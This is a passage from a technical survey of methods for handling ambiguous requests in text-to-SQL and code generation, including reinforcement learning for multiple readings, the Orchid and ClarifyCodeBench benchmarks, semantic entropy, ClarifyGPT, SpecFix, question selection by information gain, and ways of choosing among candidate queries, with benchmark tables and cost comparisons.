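*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Qwen3 4B writes 16 answers to each question. Each answer contains some reasoning and then up to five readings, with a query for each. The score depends on whether the question is ambiguous:

- For an **ambiguous** question, the score is the share of accepted queries that the answer contains.
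- For a **clear** question, it is one divided by the number of queries in the answer if one of them is correct, and zero otherwise.

For a question with two accepted readings, an answer that covers one scores 0.5 and an answer that covers both scores 1. Wrong queries don't lower either score. For a clear question, an answer scores 1 if it contains only a correct query and 0.5 if it adds an unnecessary one. Training compares each answer's score with the average for all 16 answers to the question, so the model learns nothing from a question when all its answers score the same. Unlike gap-filling, which needs written readings, this method needs only the accepted queries.

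The next table compares the trained model with others on the held-out AMBROSIA questions and on AmbiQT, which was not used to train it. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of ambiguous questions with every reading covered, and the last gives the percentage of clear questions with a correct query.

| Model | AMBROSIA | AmbiQT | Clear AMBROSIA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompt only | 3.8 | 9.3 | 22.0 |
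| Qwen3 235B, prompt only | 18.3 | 38.2 | 74.1 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 16.0 | – | 82.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to copy reference answers | 58.8 | 9.1 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 49.1 | 88.7 |

The rise from 3.8% to 74.1% overstates what the model learned about ambiguity. Its score on clear questions also rose, from 22.0% to 88.7%, so a good part of the improvement must come from better SQL and a better grasp of the benchmark's requirements. GPT-5.4 is a fairer comparison because it trailed the trained model by only 6.5 points on clear questions. It trailed by 58 points on ambiguous ones, which suggests a real difference in the readings the two models list.

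However, unlike GPT-5.4, the small model had trained on AMBROSIA's three kinds of ambiguity. On AmbiQT, where the small model had no such advantage, it beat the much larger Qwen model by 11 points. Training to copy reference answers did not transfer at all.

Writing out the readings made little difference to coverage. A version trained to return only queries covered 71.8% of the 131 AMBROSIA questions, three fewer than the version that also wrote readings. The readings mainly help the user choose a query. Annotators checked 92 pairs of readings and queries, and 91.7% of their judgements were that the two matched. When a reading doesn't match its query, a user who picks the right reading could still get the wrong query.

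### Coverage and speed compared

Jiang and colleagues also tested most of these methods in one evaluation, counting only the first five queries. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-14B as the base model, except for gap-filling and LogicalBeam, which used their own trained models. For ODIN, whose code is not public, they took the published results with Claude 3 Haiku. They did not include the reinforcement-learning model. The table gives the percentage of questions with both readings covered and the running time relative to ordinary beam search. "Vague" refers to 373 vague questions from AMBROSIA.

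| Method | Time | Column | Table | Join | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1× | 16.4 | 23.8 | 40.3 | 6.3 |
| Plain prompt for several readings | 1.59× | 23.8 | 58.4 | 33.5 | 13.1 |
| Reasoning ensemble | 10.9× | 16.0 | 21.7 | 19.7 | 6.0 |
| CLEAR | 6.36× | 32.4 | 36.3 | 38.6 | 11.1 |
| Readings with gap-filling | 2.54× | 38.8 | 36.7 | 6.1 | 19.6 |
| LogicalBeam | 3.96× | 27.4 | 49.8 | 63.2 | 3.0 |
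| SchemaBeam | 1.1× | 44.5 | 54.5 | 76.6 | 19.2 |
| ODIN | – | 43.7 | 60.0 | 58.3 | – |

SchemaBeam, which Jiang and colleagues developed themselves, performs best overall and adds the least time. But the plain prompt beat it on table questions, and gap-filling roughly matched it on vague ones, where their results differ by one or two questions.

The reasoning ensemble prompts the model to solve each question in three ways: filling in a query skeleton, following worked examples, and breaking the question into parts. It took the longest and covered fewer readings than beam search. On column, table and vague questions, it raised the share of questions with at least one correct query by about three points. Changing how the model works towards an answer can therefore fix some errors, but it rarely changes which reading the model follows.

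CLEAR, a prompting system from 2025, uses worked examples and step-by-step reasoning to match each phrase in the question to tables and columns. It performed much better in its original tests with GPT-4o than with the weaker models Jiang and colleagues tried, so its row probably understates how well it could perform with a current commercial model.

Gap-filling almost never covered both readings of a join question, probably because the readings differ only in how the database stores its data. A shop's district may be in the `shop` table or in a separate `shop_district` table, but in plain English both readings come out as "What district is each shop in?", so they would be a single item in a list of meanings. For the same reason, a user who saw the two queries would often not care which one ran, as long as both tables were up to date.

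### Extra queries for clear questions

None of the coverage figures measure the extra work that a long list creates for the user. A method that always returns five queries does so even when the question is clear, and the user then has to reject at least four of them or work out that some are equivalent.

Prompted models often return extra queries for clear questions, which lowers their precision, the share of returned queries that are correct. If a model returned exactly one query for every clear question, its precision would equal the share of questions it answered correctly. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* reports that GPT-5.4 at the low reasoning setting answered 78.0% of clear questions correctly, with a precision of 58.8%. At the high setting it answered 82.2% correctly, but its precision fell to 53.8%, so the extra reasoning that helped with ambiguous questions also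 produced more unnecessary alternatives for clear ones. The reinforcement-learning model had a smaller gap, with 88.7% answered correctly and a precision of 74.7%.

Gap-filling can add readings but cannot remove them. On ambiguous AMBROSIA questions, only 26.3% of its queries were correct, compared with 77.5% for the reinforcement-learning model. Saparina and Lapata argue that users can ignore irrelevant readings. This is reasonable when the reading is irrelevant, because users can judge a sentence in plain English, but less convincing when the reading is right and its query is wrong, because users would need to check the SQL. Their method found a correct query for 77.9% of clear questions, compared with 35.9% for direct prompting, but that score did not penalize extra queries either.

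The extra queries matter more when fewer questions are ambiguous. Suppose 110 of 1,000 questions are ambiguous, in line with the 11% estimate for column names. If a method covers every reading for 74% of those and adds an unnecessary query to a fifth of the clear questions, about 81 users get a complete set of readings and 178 get a choice they did not need.

The mix of questions in the training data affects this balance. The reinforcement-learning model was trained on three ambiguous questions for every clear one, a far higher proportion than most estimates for real use. Training on the original mix, which had more than two clear questions for each ambiguous one, nearly eliminated the unnecessary queries, but coverage of ambiguous questions fell from 74.1% to 9.2%.

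## Experiments with blurred requirements and one hidden correct answer

AmbiQT and AMBROSIA accept every reasonable reading of a question, but a user usually has only one in mind. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) introduced Orchid, a benchmark that recreates this situation for Python. Orchid blurs the clear descriptions of 1,304 programming tasks but keeps the original tests, so a program passes only if it follows the reading that the clear description spelled out.

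### Four ways to blur a task

Orchid uses the 164 tasks of HumanEval+ and 1,140 from BigCodeBench, a set of harder tasks that rely more on software libraries. Each task has four rewritten descriptions, one for each kind of ambiguity:

| Kind | Source of the doubt | Example | The two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A word | Keep the strings that contain a "pattern" | Literal text, or a search expression with wildcards |
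| Syntactic | The grammar | "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it" | "It" is the sorted list, or the original one |
| Semantic | A phrase | Remove "duplicate occurrences" from a list | Drop every repeated number, or keep the first copy |
| Vague | A missing detail | Return "the product of the digits" | All the digits, or only the odd ones |

DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from late 2024, wrote the new descriptions. It then judged whether each one sounded natural and could lead to different programs, and if not, tried again up to five times. People checked and corrected all 1,312 descriptions for 328 of the tasks, which took more than 246 hours. People did not check the other 3,904 descriptions, so their results appear separately.

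The two readings of the earlier request to remove duplicates lead to these programs (in shortened form):

```python
def drop_repeated(numbers):
    return [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]

def keep_first(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

Given [3, 1, 3, 2], the first program returns [1, 2] and the second returns [3, 1, 2]. The original HumanEval task is to remove every element that occurs more than once, so only the first program passes the hidden tests. Orchid counts the second as a failure, although it is a fair answer to the blurred request and many programmers would write it.

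The digits example is more extreme. The original task is to compute the product of the odd digits only, and the new wording gives no hint of that. Other rewrites may do no harm. For example, in standard Python, turning a list of small integers into a set usually puts them in ascending order, so the two readings of the sorting request often produce the same list.

### What five attempts recover

The researchers sampled five programs for each description from each of six models. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost on the HumanEval+ tasks when the description was blurred. The first number in each cell is the loss at pass@1 and the second is the loss at pass@5. One task is worth 0.6 points.

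| Model | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 34B | 4.4 / 3.7 | 2.9 / 2.4 | 2.3 / 0.6 | 7.1 / 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.6 / 6.1 | 3.8 / 1.8 | 2.9 / 1.2 | 9.2 / 6.1 |
| GPT-4 | 8.8 / 12.8 | 3.7 / 4.9 | 6.3 / 9.8 | 12.6 / 16.5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 8.7 / 4.9 | 31.1 / 22.6 | 2.4 / 6.7 | 8.8 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.0 / 2.4 | 2.3 / 3.7 | 7.1 / 8.5 | 11.5 / 12.2 |
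| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1 / 2.4 | 1.6 / 2.4 | 4.0 / 3.0 | 4.4 / 6.1 |

Blurring lowers the scores in the table by an average of 6.6 points at both pass@1 and pass@5. If it only caused random failures, five attempts would recover most of them, and the loss at pass@5 would be much smaller. With five attempts, DeepSeek-V3 solved 139 of the 164 clear tasks but only 119 of the vague ones. The extra attempts added about three points in each case, so they did not narrow the gap. One would expect this if the model keeps following some other reading, or if the rewrite removed a detail that no reader could guess.

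Claude 3.5 recovered more under syntactic ambiguity, where its loss shrank from 31.1 to 22.6 points. But ambiguity alone is unlikely to explain such a large loss, because each of the other five models lost less than five points on the same descriptions, with one attempt or with five. Five attempts also raised Claude 3.5's score on clear tasks by 15 points, compared with 3.5 for DeepSeek-V3, so many of Claude 3.5's failures were probably random.

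GPT-4's results on BigCodeBench are harder to believe. On the 164 tasks that people had checked, its pass@1 score fell by between 28.7 and 30.1 points for each of the four kinds of ambiguity. No other model's score fell by more than about ten points, and syntactic rewrites barely affected the other models. Four different kinds of rewrite should not lower a score by nearly the same amount. A fault in the way the software prompted GPT-4 or extracted its code could have this effect, but *Clarity Is Not Assumed* offers no explanation. The same pattern appears on the unchecked tasks.

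Across all the models and tasks, the average loss is 7.2 points at pass@1 and 7.1 at pass@5, but without GPT-4's suspicious results on BigCodeBench, it is 4.4 points at both. The paper's claim that ambiguity hurts highly advanced models most also depends heavily on those results. On HumanEval+, the newest model, DeepSeek-R1, lost the least.

The most harmful kind of ambiguity varied across benchmarks and models. Vagueness hurt performance the most for five of the six models on HumanEval+, while semantic ambiguity hurt it the most for all six on the unchecked BigCodeBench tasks.

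Five of the six models date from 2023 or 2024, and the sixth, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models. It deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming tasks and let the models ask questions before writing code. When a question matched a deleted detail, the software supplied that detail. GPT-5 solved 52.5% of the original tasks and 41.1% of the blurred ones. Even though they could ask, all the models did worse on the blurred tasks, by 7.8 to 19.8 percentage points.

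The average task lacked 1.65 details, but GPT-5 asked only 0.70 clarifying questions per task and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, though many of its questions were not about the missing details. When a task lacked two details, the best model asked about both only 8% of the time.

Part of the loss comes from ordinary mistakes. Fang and colleagues analyse three failures, and in two of them the remaining text still ruled out the faulty program. One task asked for the shortest palindrome that starts with a given string, and the program printed the string followed by its full reverse, which is a palindrome but not the shortest. The other task described a stack of 100 cards, and the program began with an empty stack.

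### Disagreement as a warning sign

A user has no hidden tests, but software can compare the candidate programs with one another. The Orchid researchers measured a conflict rate, the share of pairs of programs for the same description that passed different sets of tests. On HumanEval+, blurring the descriptions raised this rate from 14.1% to 28.3% for GPT-4, from 6.8% to 17.5% for DeepSeek-V3, and only from 16.8% to 21.2% for Claude 3.5. Claude 3.5's programs conflicted on clear tasks about as often as DeepSeek-V3's did on blurred ones, so the conflict rate that signals an unclear request would differ between the two models.

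Asking a model directly whether a description is ambiguous works poorly. Claude 3.5 flagged 97% of the lexically ambiguous descriptions from HumanEval+, but only 50.8% of the descriptions it flagged were blurred. With equal numbers of clear and blurred descriptions, it must have flagged about 94% of the clear ones too.

**Semantic entropy** turns disagreement into a number. The software generates some inputs, runs every candidate on them and sorts the candidates into behaviour classes. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the pool in each class, the semantic entropy is

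H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For a pool split 90 to 10, H is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.33 nats. Here are some possible pools of 20 programs:

| Behaviour of the 20 programs | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|
| All 20 behave alike | 0 |
| 18 behave one way and 2 another | 0.33 |
| 10 behave one way and 10 another | 0.69 |
| 10 behave alike and 10 each have a different fault | 1.84 |

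The last two rows show why high entropy doesn't always mean that a request is ambiguous. An even split between two readings scores 0.69, while a clear request that the model often gets wrong can score more than twice as much. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi's method of writing out the readings first is one way to separate ambiguity from model error.

### ClarifyGPT

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) treats a request as ambiguous if any two candidates give different outputs, which is the same as an entropy above zero. To find such differences, the system has a language model write a few test inputs, including awkward ones. It then makes many more by changing these slightly, such as by adding one to a number or repeating part of a string.

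If all the candidates agree on these inputs, the system returns one of them. Otherwise it picks one program at random from each behaviour class and gives them to the model. The model identifies which part of the request could have caused the differences and writes questions about it. The system appends the user's answers to the request and generates a final program.

With GPT-4, the rule flagged 140 of 427 MBPP problems, and the model wrote an average of 2.85 questions for each, which ten people answered. Pass@1 rose from 71.0% to 80.8%, or about 42 more correct programs. A rival tool that asked questions about every request reached 73.8%.

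However, the people who answered could see the problem's unit tests, including the expected outputs, and Mu and colleagues used those same tests to score the programs. The participants learned from the tests what the program should do, which a real user would already know, but they could also pick up details that a real user would not have thought to mention.

The rule can miss ambiguous requests and can also flag clear ones. It gives these false alarms because any slip that changes a program's output looks like a second reading of the request. If one program in 50 contains such a slip, a pool of 20 will disagree about a third of the time even when the request is clear. If one in ten does, the pool will disagree 88% of the time. Drawing more candidates makes false alarms more common.

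The opposite failure does more harm because nobody receives a warning. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, gave DeepSeek-V3 a request to delete "repeating" connections from a graph. As in the duplicates example, this could mean deleting every connection that appears more than once or keeping the first copy of each. The request included an example showing the first meaning, but all 20 programs followed the second. The entropy was zero, so ClarifyGPT's rule would have classified the request as clear and returned a wrong program.

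After twenty identical results, the model may still produce the other reading with a probability of up to about 14% per attempt (a 95% upper limit). But generating a larger pool to look for it takes unnecessary computation when the example in the request already gives the answer.

### SpecFix

Jia and colleagues built a system called SpecFix, which uses such examples to rewrite the request. It works in six steps:

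1. **Sample.** The model writes 20 programs. It also extracts any examples of inputs and outputs from the request.
2. **Sort.** The software groups the programs into behaviour classes and computes the entropy.
3. **Check.** It computes each class's example consistency, which is the share of the examples that the class gets right.
4. **Select or repair.** If any class satisfies every example, the software selects the largest one that does. If none does, it takes a program from the largest class and has the model correct it, using the examples it failed.
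5. **Rewrite.** The model receives the selected program, the rejected ones and their outputs. It changes the request as little as possible so that the wording fits only the selected behaviour.
6. **Test the new wording.** The model writes 20 programs for the new request. The software keeps the new wording if entropy falls and example consistency rises, and repeats the process up to three times.

(The paper's formal definition has both inequality signs reversed, but its text and algorithm agree on the direction given here.) The condition on entropy has to allow a tie because, in the graph problem, entropy starts at zero and cannot fall. All 20 programs for that problem contradicted the example, so the system had to repair one first. It then added an instruction to keep only connections that appear exactly once, after which DeepSeek-V3 consistently wrote the correct program.

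Another case shows why SpecFix checks programs against the example before any vote. The request was to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels", again with an example. Only 10% of DeepSeek-V3's programs did both in order, as the example required. The other 90% swapped the case of the consonants alone. A vote would have returned one of those, but SpecFix selected the smaller class because it satisfied the example. It then put "Additionally" before the second instruction, and every program generated from the new wording was correct.

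The table shows pass@1 in per cent before and after SpecFix, first on the requests that SpecFix changed and then on the whole benchmark. MBPP+ is a version of MBPP with extra tests.

| Benchmark | Model | Requests changed | Changed requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | DeepSeek-V3 | 20.1% | 45.8 → 66.6 | 87.8 → 92.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 20.7% | 43.9 → 59.1 | 84.4 → 87.7 |
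| | GPT-4o | 39.6% | 58.2 → 72.3 | 82.0 → 87.6 |
| MBPP+ | DeepSeek-V3 | 19.3% | 37.7 → 52.1 | 79.4 → 82.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 16.9% | 40.0 → 58.1 | 79.2 → 82.3 |
| | GPT-4o | 31.8% | 52.7 → 60.0 | 78.2 → 80.6 |

SpecFix changed 23.9% of all requests. Jia and colleagues report a 33.7% gain on the changed requests and a 4.3% gain overall. They call the overall gain absolute, but both figures match the average relative improvements in their tables. In percentage points, the gains are about 15 and 3.6.

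Most of the benefit came from the examples. In a test with GPT-4o on HumanEval+, aiming only for lower entropy improved pass@1 by 0.9%, aiming only for example consistency by 4.2%, and aiming for both by 6.8%. Lower entropy often brought no improvement in correctness. SpecFix changed 120 MBPP+ requests for GPT-4o. Entropy fell for about 103 of them, but the share of correct programs rose for only about 31 and fell for about 17 (averages over three runs).

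The experiment also tested a version of ClarifyGPT in which the model answered its own questions using only the examples in the request. That version improved pass@1 by an average of only 0.4 points, so the questions helped little without a person who knew the answer. In the case-swapping example, four of the model's five questions were irrelevant, and its answer to the fifth did not resolve the ambiguity.

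Simply telling GPT-4o to find and fix ambiguities lowered its pass@1 on MBPP+ from 78.2% to 76.0%. The model rewrote 82.5% of the requests, which fits the Orchid finding that models flag almost everything as ambiguous when asked.

A better-worded request should help other models as well as the one that rewrote it. When Jia and colleagues gave each model's rewrites to the other two models, pass@1 on the changed requests rose by an average of 4.7 points (a relative gain of 9.6%). It fell in three of the twelve pairings, so some rewrites suited only the model that produced them.

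By step four, SpecFix already has a program that is supposed to satisfy every example, and it could return that program without rewriting the request. The published comparisons do not test this alternative, so they do not show how often it would have been enough. Rewriting still has an advantage if people will read or reuse the request, because they can check a sentence more easily than a program. Both approaches depend on the examples, and when a request has none, SpecFix can only reinforce the model's most common interpretation, which may not be the user's.

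### Choosing a question to ask

A user who gave no examples can still answer a question, and the candidate pool can help to choose a good one. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*, ask GPT-4 or a similar model for several queries with a probability for each. The software then compares the queries piece by piece to find where they differ. For the request "List employees who joined after 2020 in sales", they give four candidates:

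| Query | Columns returned | Joining date | Department | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | After 1 January 2020 | Sales | 0.4 |
| 2 | ID and name | After 1 January 2020 | Sales | 0.2 |
| 3 | All | 1 January 2021 or later | Sales | 0.2 |
| 4 | ID and name | 1 January 2021 or later | Sales or marketing | 0.2 |

The system could ask about the columns, the date or the department. It picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the pool's current entropy minus its average entropy after the user answers. Here the entropy is over whole queries, and the pool starts at 1.92 bits.

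Suppose the system asks about the columns. With probability 0.6, the user wants all of them, which leaves query 1 twice as likely as query 3 and 0.92 bits of uncertainty. With probability 0.4, the user wants only the ID and name, which leaves queries 2 and 4 equally likely and 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.95 bits, so the information gain is 0.97 bits.

Each query implies one definite answer to each question, so the gain equals the entropy of the answer. A 60/40 split gives 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for a question with two answers. The date question also splits the pool 60/40, while the department question splits it 80/20 and gains only 0.72 bits. Asking about the columns and then the date always identifies the query in two questions. Starting with the department takes 2.4 questions on average.

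This measure doesn't account for how much a difference matters to the user. The column and date questions score the same, but extra columns are a small nuisance, while the wrong date changes which employees appear. Small errors in the code can also lead to wasted questions. If one candidate contains a misspelled column name, a piece-by-piece comparison will treat the misspelling as another option, unless the software first runs the queries and discards those that fail.

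Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 290 Spider questions for which the model gave its best query a probability below 0.7. Choosing questions for the user by expected information gain led to the correct result in 76.6% of cases, compared with 72.1% when always asking about the most probable option and 70.1% when asking at random (though the paper's breakdown by difficulty implies 67.5%). A simulated user who knew the reference query gave the answers, but real users may misunderstand a question or not know the answer.

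The gains were smaller on the harder Spider 2.0 benchmark. Adding the questions to four existing systems raised their accuracy by about three points each, and the best went from 24.9% to 27.9%. A good question narrows the pool of candidates, but it cannot help if the pool contains no correct query. The questions also include only readings that at least one candidate follows, so if 20 programs share the same wrong reading, there is no question to ask.

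### Marking the uncertain parts

A system can also use its pool of candidates to inform the user without asking a question. *R-U-SURE?* (Johnson, Tarlow and Walder, 2023) presents a method for coding assistants that suggest the next lines of a program. The method shows the user one suggestion and highlights the parts that the user is most likely to change. To find these parts, it draws 31 samples from the model and treats each as something the user might want to write.

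The method scores a highlighted suggestion by how useful it would be for each of those possible intentions. In a simplified version of the scoring, a token that the user keeps earns 1 point if it is unmarked and 0.7 if it is marked, because the user spends time checking marked code. A token that the user has to delete costs 1 point if it is unmarked and only 0.3 if it is marked, because a warned user finds the mistake faster. If the user keeps a token with probability p, the expected scores are

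unmarked: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

marked: 0.7p − 0.3(1 − p) = p − 0.3

Marking is better when p is below 0.7. If 60% of the samples use `student_number` and the rest use `admission_number`, the method should therefore mark the column name. The full version also has to align each sample with the suggestion, keep the marks in sensible places in the code, and add a penalty for each separate place the user must edit.

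A simpler method would highlight every token the model gave a low probability, but this misses code that depends on an earlier choice. For example, once a program has opened a file in an unusual format, the model may give a very high probability to the lines that read that format, but the user will have to replace them all if the format is wrong. Comparing whole samples reveals these lines, because the samples that open another kind of file also continue differently.

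Johnson and colleagues tested the method with a five-billion-parameter model on 45,000 gaps in real Java, JavaScript, C++ and Python files. They counted a mark as correct if the token differed from the original file. The F1 score, which combines the share of marks that were correct with the share of differing tokens that were marked, was 72.1 out of 100, compared with 64.4 for the best rule based on token probabilities. No programmers took part in these tests. In an earlier user study that they cite, programmers finished their edits significantly faster with highlights that predicted edits than with highlights based on token probabilities, and strongly preferred the predicted edits.

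## Comparisons of ways to pick one candidate

Often nobody is available to clarify the request, so the software has to choose a candidate itself. Suppose a model has written these five queries for the earlier request to list the ids of all students. The probabilities are invented.

| No. | Query | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `SELECT student_number FROM students` | 101, 102 | 0.40 |
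| 2 | `SELECT student_number FROM students WHERE name IS NOT NULL` | 101, 102 | 0.20 |
| 3 | `SELECT admission_number FROM students` | A-2207, A-2214 | 0.05 |
| 4 | `SELECT studnet_number FROM students` | Error | 0.01 |
| 5 | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM students` | 2 | 0.03 |

Queries 1 and 3 are each correct under a different reading of "ids". Query 2 would leave out a student whose name is missing, but this small error does not show up with the current data. Query 4 misspells a column, and query 5 is based on a misunderstanding of the task.

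### Failures, probabilities and votes

The simplest selector runs every query and drops the ones that fail. Here it removes query 4 and keeps the rest.

Ranking by probability needs no database. The software multiplies the probabilities of a query's tokens and returns the query with the highest product, which is query 1. Long programs have more factors below one, so this rule favors short programs. A common alternative compares the average log probability of a query's n tokens:

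(1/n) × [ln P(w₁) + ln P(w₂ | w₁) + … + ln P(w_n | w₁, …, w_n₋₁)]

If query 1 has 6 tokens and query 2 has 11, their averages correspond to 85.8% and 86.4% per token, so this rule returns query 2. The extra condition halves query 2's total probability, but most of the condition's tokens are easy to predict once it has begun. In *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022) found that selecting by average did worse as the pool grew, because it favored programs with needless repetition.

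Execution voting ignores the probabilities and compares results. Queries 1 and 2 return the same rows, so they form a class of two and outvote the others. Shi and colleagues derive the same choice from a general principle, minimum Bayes risk, which means picking the answer with the smallest expected loss. Since nobody knows the right program, the candidates themselves stand in for it. The loss of a program p is

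L(p) = sum over all candidates q of ℓ(p, q)

where ℓ(p, q) is 0 if p and q give the same output on every input tried, and 1 otherwise. A program that fails counts as different from every other program, even from one that fails in the same way. In a pool of N candidates, a working program from a class of m has a loss of N − m, so the smallest loss always belongs to the largest class. In the example, queries 1 and 2 have a loss of 3 and the others a loss of 4. The method, MBR-Exec, breaks the tie by probability and returns query 1.

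Running the programs on more inputs can reveal differences that one input misses. If the software also ran the queries on a database containing a student with no name, queries 1 and 2 would give different results, and all five queries would have a loss of 4. A softer version of ℓ uses the fraction of inputs on which two programs differ. Queries 1 and 2 would then each have a loss of 3.5, still the lowest of the five. In tests on MBPP, Shi and colleagues got better results with several inputs than with one, but found no significant difference between the two versions of ℓ.

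With the older Codex model, a single sampled query was correct for 48.5% of the Spider questions, and MBR-Exec's choice from 25 samples was correct for 63.6%. Returning the most probable query that ran without an error did better than MBR-Exec at every sample size. Much of the improvement on Spider therefore probably came from avoiding broken queries, which can be done without comparing results.

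### A model as judge

A language model can also judge the candidates. It receives them with the request and their results, and picks the query that best answers the request. In the example, it could reject query 5 because that query returns a single number, not a list. If three of the five queries had counted the students, voting would have returned the count, but the model could still have rejected it.

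With **ranking**, the judge sees all the candidates at once, which takes one call. With a **tournament**, the judge compares two candidates, then compares each winner with the next candidate, so five candidates take four calls.

Bai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeSQL*, combine a tournament with voting. Their system enters one query from each behaviour class, so that equivalent queries do not compete. Every pair meets twice, once in each order, because a judge may favor whichever query comes first. The score of a class C is

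score(C) = number of queries in C × number of comparisons won by C

Ties go to the larger class. In the example, suppose the judge always prefers the admission number to the student number, and prefers either to the count:

| Class | Queries | Wins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student number | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Admission number | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Count | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The student numbers win the tie, even though the judge preferred the admission numbers. If the pool had not contained the count, the student-number class would have won no comparisons and scored zero, and the system would have returned the admission numbers. The presence of a useless query can therefore affect which of two good queries the user receives.

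The weights helped in practice, though. The next table gives execution accuracy, in per cent, on BIRD's 1,534 development questions with eight candidates per question. The judge was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, either only prompted or trained on pairs of correct and incorrect queries.

| Model that wrote the queries | Voting | Prompted judge, no weights | Prompted judge, weights | Trained judge, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
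| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.4 | 60.8 | 65.0 | 67.0 |
| XiYanSQL 7B | 63.0 | 59.6 | 65.0 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 67.7 | 66.0 | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| XiYanSQL 32B | 68.5 | 64.9 | 69.2 | 70.5 |

With all four models, the prompted judge did worse than voting when the weights were removed. Class size evidently provides information that a small judge cannot get from the queries. Across six models and five pool sizes, the weighted tournament beat voting by an average of 1.3 percentage points with the prompted judge and 3.3 with the trained one.

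The trained judge learned from BIRD's training questions, so it may have learned some of the benchmark's conventions, such as which columns an answer should include, as well as how to spot mistakes. Bai and colleagues tested it only on BIRD, so their results do not distinguish between these two kinds of learning.

Comparing only one query per class also saves calls. With 64 candidates from Qwen 7B, this took an average of 49 comparisons per question, while comparing every pair of working queries took 876.

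### The same five candidates on four models

Studies of single selectors use different models, prompts and pools, which makes their gains hard to compare. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed these differences in *Are These Modules Worth Their Cost?*. For each BIRD development question, they sampled five queries from a plain prompt at temperature 0.8 and gave the same five to every selector. The model that wrote the queries was also the judge and was given each query's result. The ceiling is pass@5, and all figures are percentages.

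| Method | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query, temperature 0 | 49.7 | 56.3 | 59.8 | 61.3 |
| First of the five | 49.7 | 56.5 | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| Voting | 51.1 | 57.3 | 60.9 | 62.7 |
| Ranking | 50.5 | 59.0 | 61.6 | 63.8 |
| Tournament | 51.2 | 58.5 | 61.9 | 63.9 |
| Ceiling | 56.9 | 60.6 | 64.5 | 66.8 |

Even a perfect selector would have gained only 4 to 7 points over the first query. None of the five queries matched the reference for a third of the questions with GPT-5.4 and more than a third with GPT-4o-mini. Some of those references are wrong, as the audit of BIRD found, and a selector cannot correct those errors.

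All twelve gains over the first query were statistically significant. Voting gained between 0.85 and 1.4 points, closing about a fifth of the distance to the ceiling for three models and a quarter for GPT-5.4. The judges' results varied more. The tournament closed 21% of the distance for GPT-4o-mini, hardly more than voting did, while ranking closed 62% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek also used reasoning when judging, which may explain part of this difference, but four models are too few to tell.

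Lin and colleagues did not test the selectors against one another, so small differences between them are weak evidence that one is better. For GPT-5.4, ranking and the tournament differed by one question out of 1,534, and the tournament cost $22 more.

The table below shows the total cost of each method in dollars for all 1,534 questions, at May 2026 prices. The method in the last row generates one query and sometimes rewrites it.

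| Method | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 0.39 | 0.55 | 1.04 | 7.31 |
| Five queries, voting | 1.97 | 2.76 | 5.22 | 35.86 |
| Five queries, ranking | 2.63 | 3.60 | 8.05 | 53.35 |
| Five queries, tournament | 4.06 | 4.74 | 10.62 | 75.44 |
| One query, rewriting after a failure | 0.47 | 0.62 | 1.10 | 7.91 |

Voting needs no further calls to the model, so it adds no cost for a user who already has five queries. A user who would otherwise generate only one query would pay five times as much. With GPT-5.4, this would be an extra $28.56 for a gain of 1.4 percentage points.

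### Rewriting instead of choosing

Lin and colleagues also tested a minimal form of the error feedback described earlier. The model writes one query and rewrites it at most once, only if the query produces an error or an empty result. If the rewrite is unusable, the system keeps the original query.

This raised accuracy to 54.6% for GPT-4o-mini, 58.1% for DeepSeek, 62.3% for Gemini and 63.3% for GPT-5.4. The gains over a single query ranged from 1.8 to 4.9 points, and all were significant. Of the 17 configurations that Lin and colleagues tested, only this one helped all four models at a consistently low cost, adding between 6% and 20% to the bill.

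Rewriting beat all three selectors for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. Ranking and the tournament did slightly better than rewriting for DeepSeek and GPT-5.4, but with GPT-5.4 they cost about seven and ten times as much, respectively. Rewriting adds the cost of a second query only when the first has visibly failed, and the new query can be correct even when every candidate in an existing pool is wrong.

Seeing a query's results helped the model more than reviewing the query a second time. When the model reviewed every query without running it, the gains fell to between 0.3 and 2.1 points, and the process cost two to three times as much as a single query. A longer procedure, in which one prompt corrected the query using its results and another checked the correction, was more accurate than every selector for all four models, although it beat the tournament by only two questions for GPT-5.4. It also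 cost less than generating five queries and voting.

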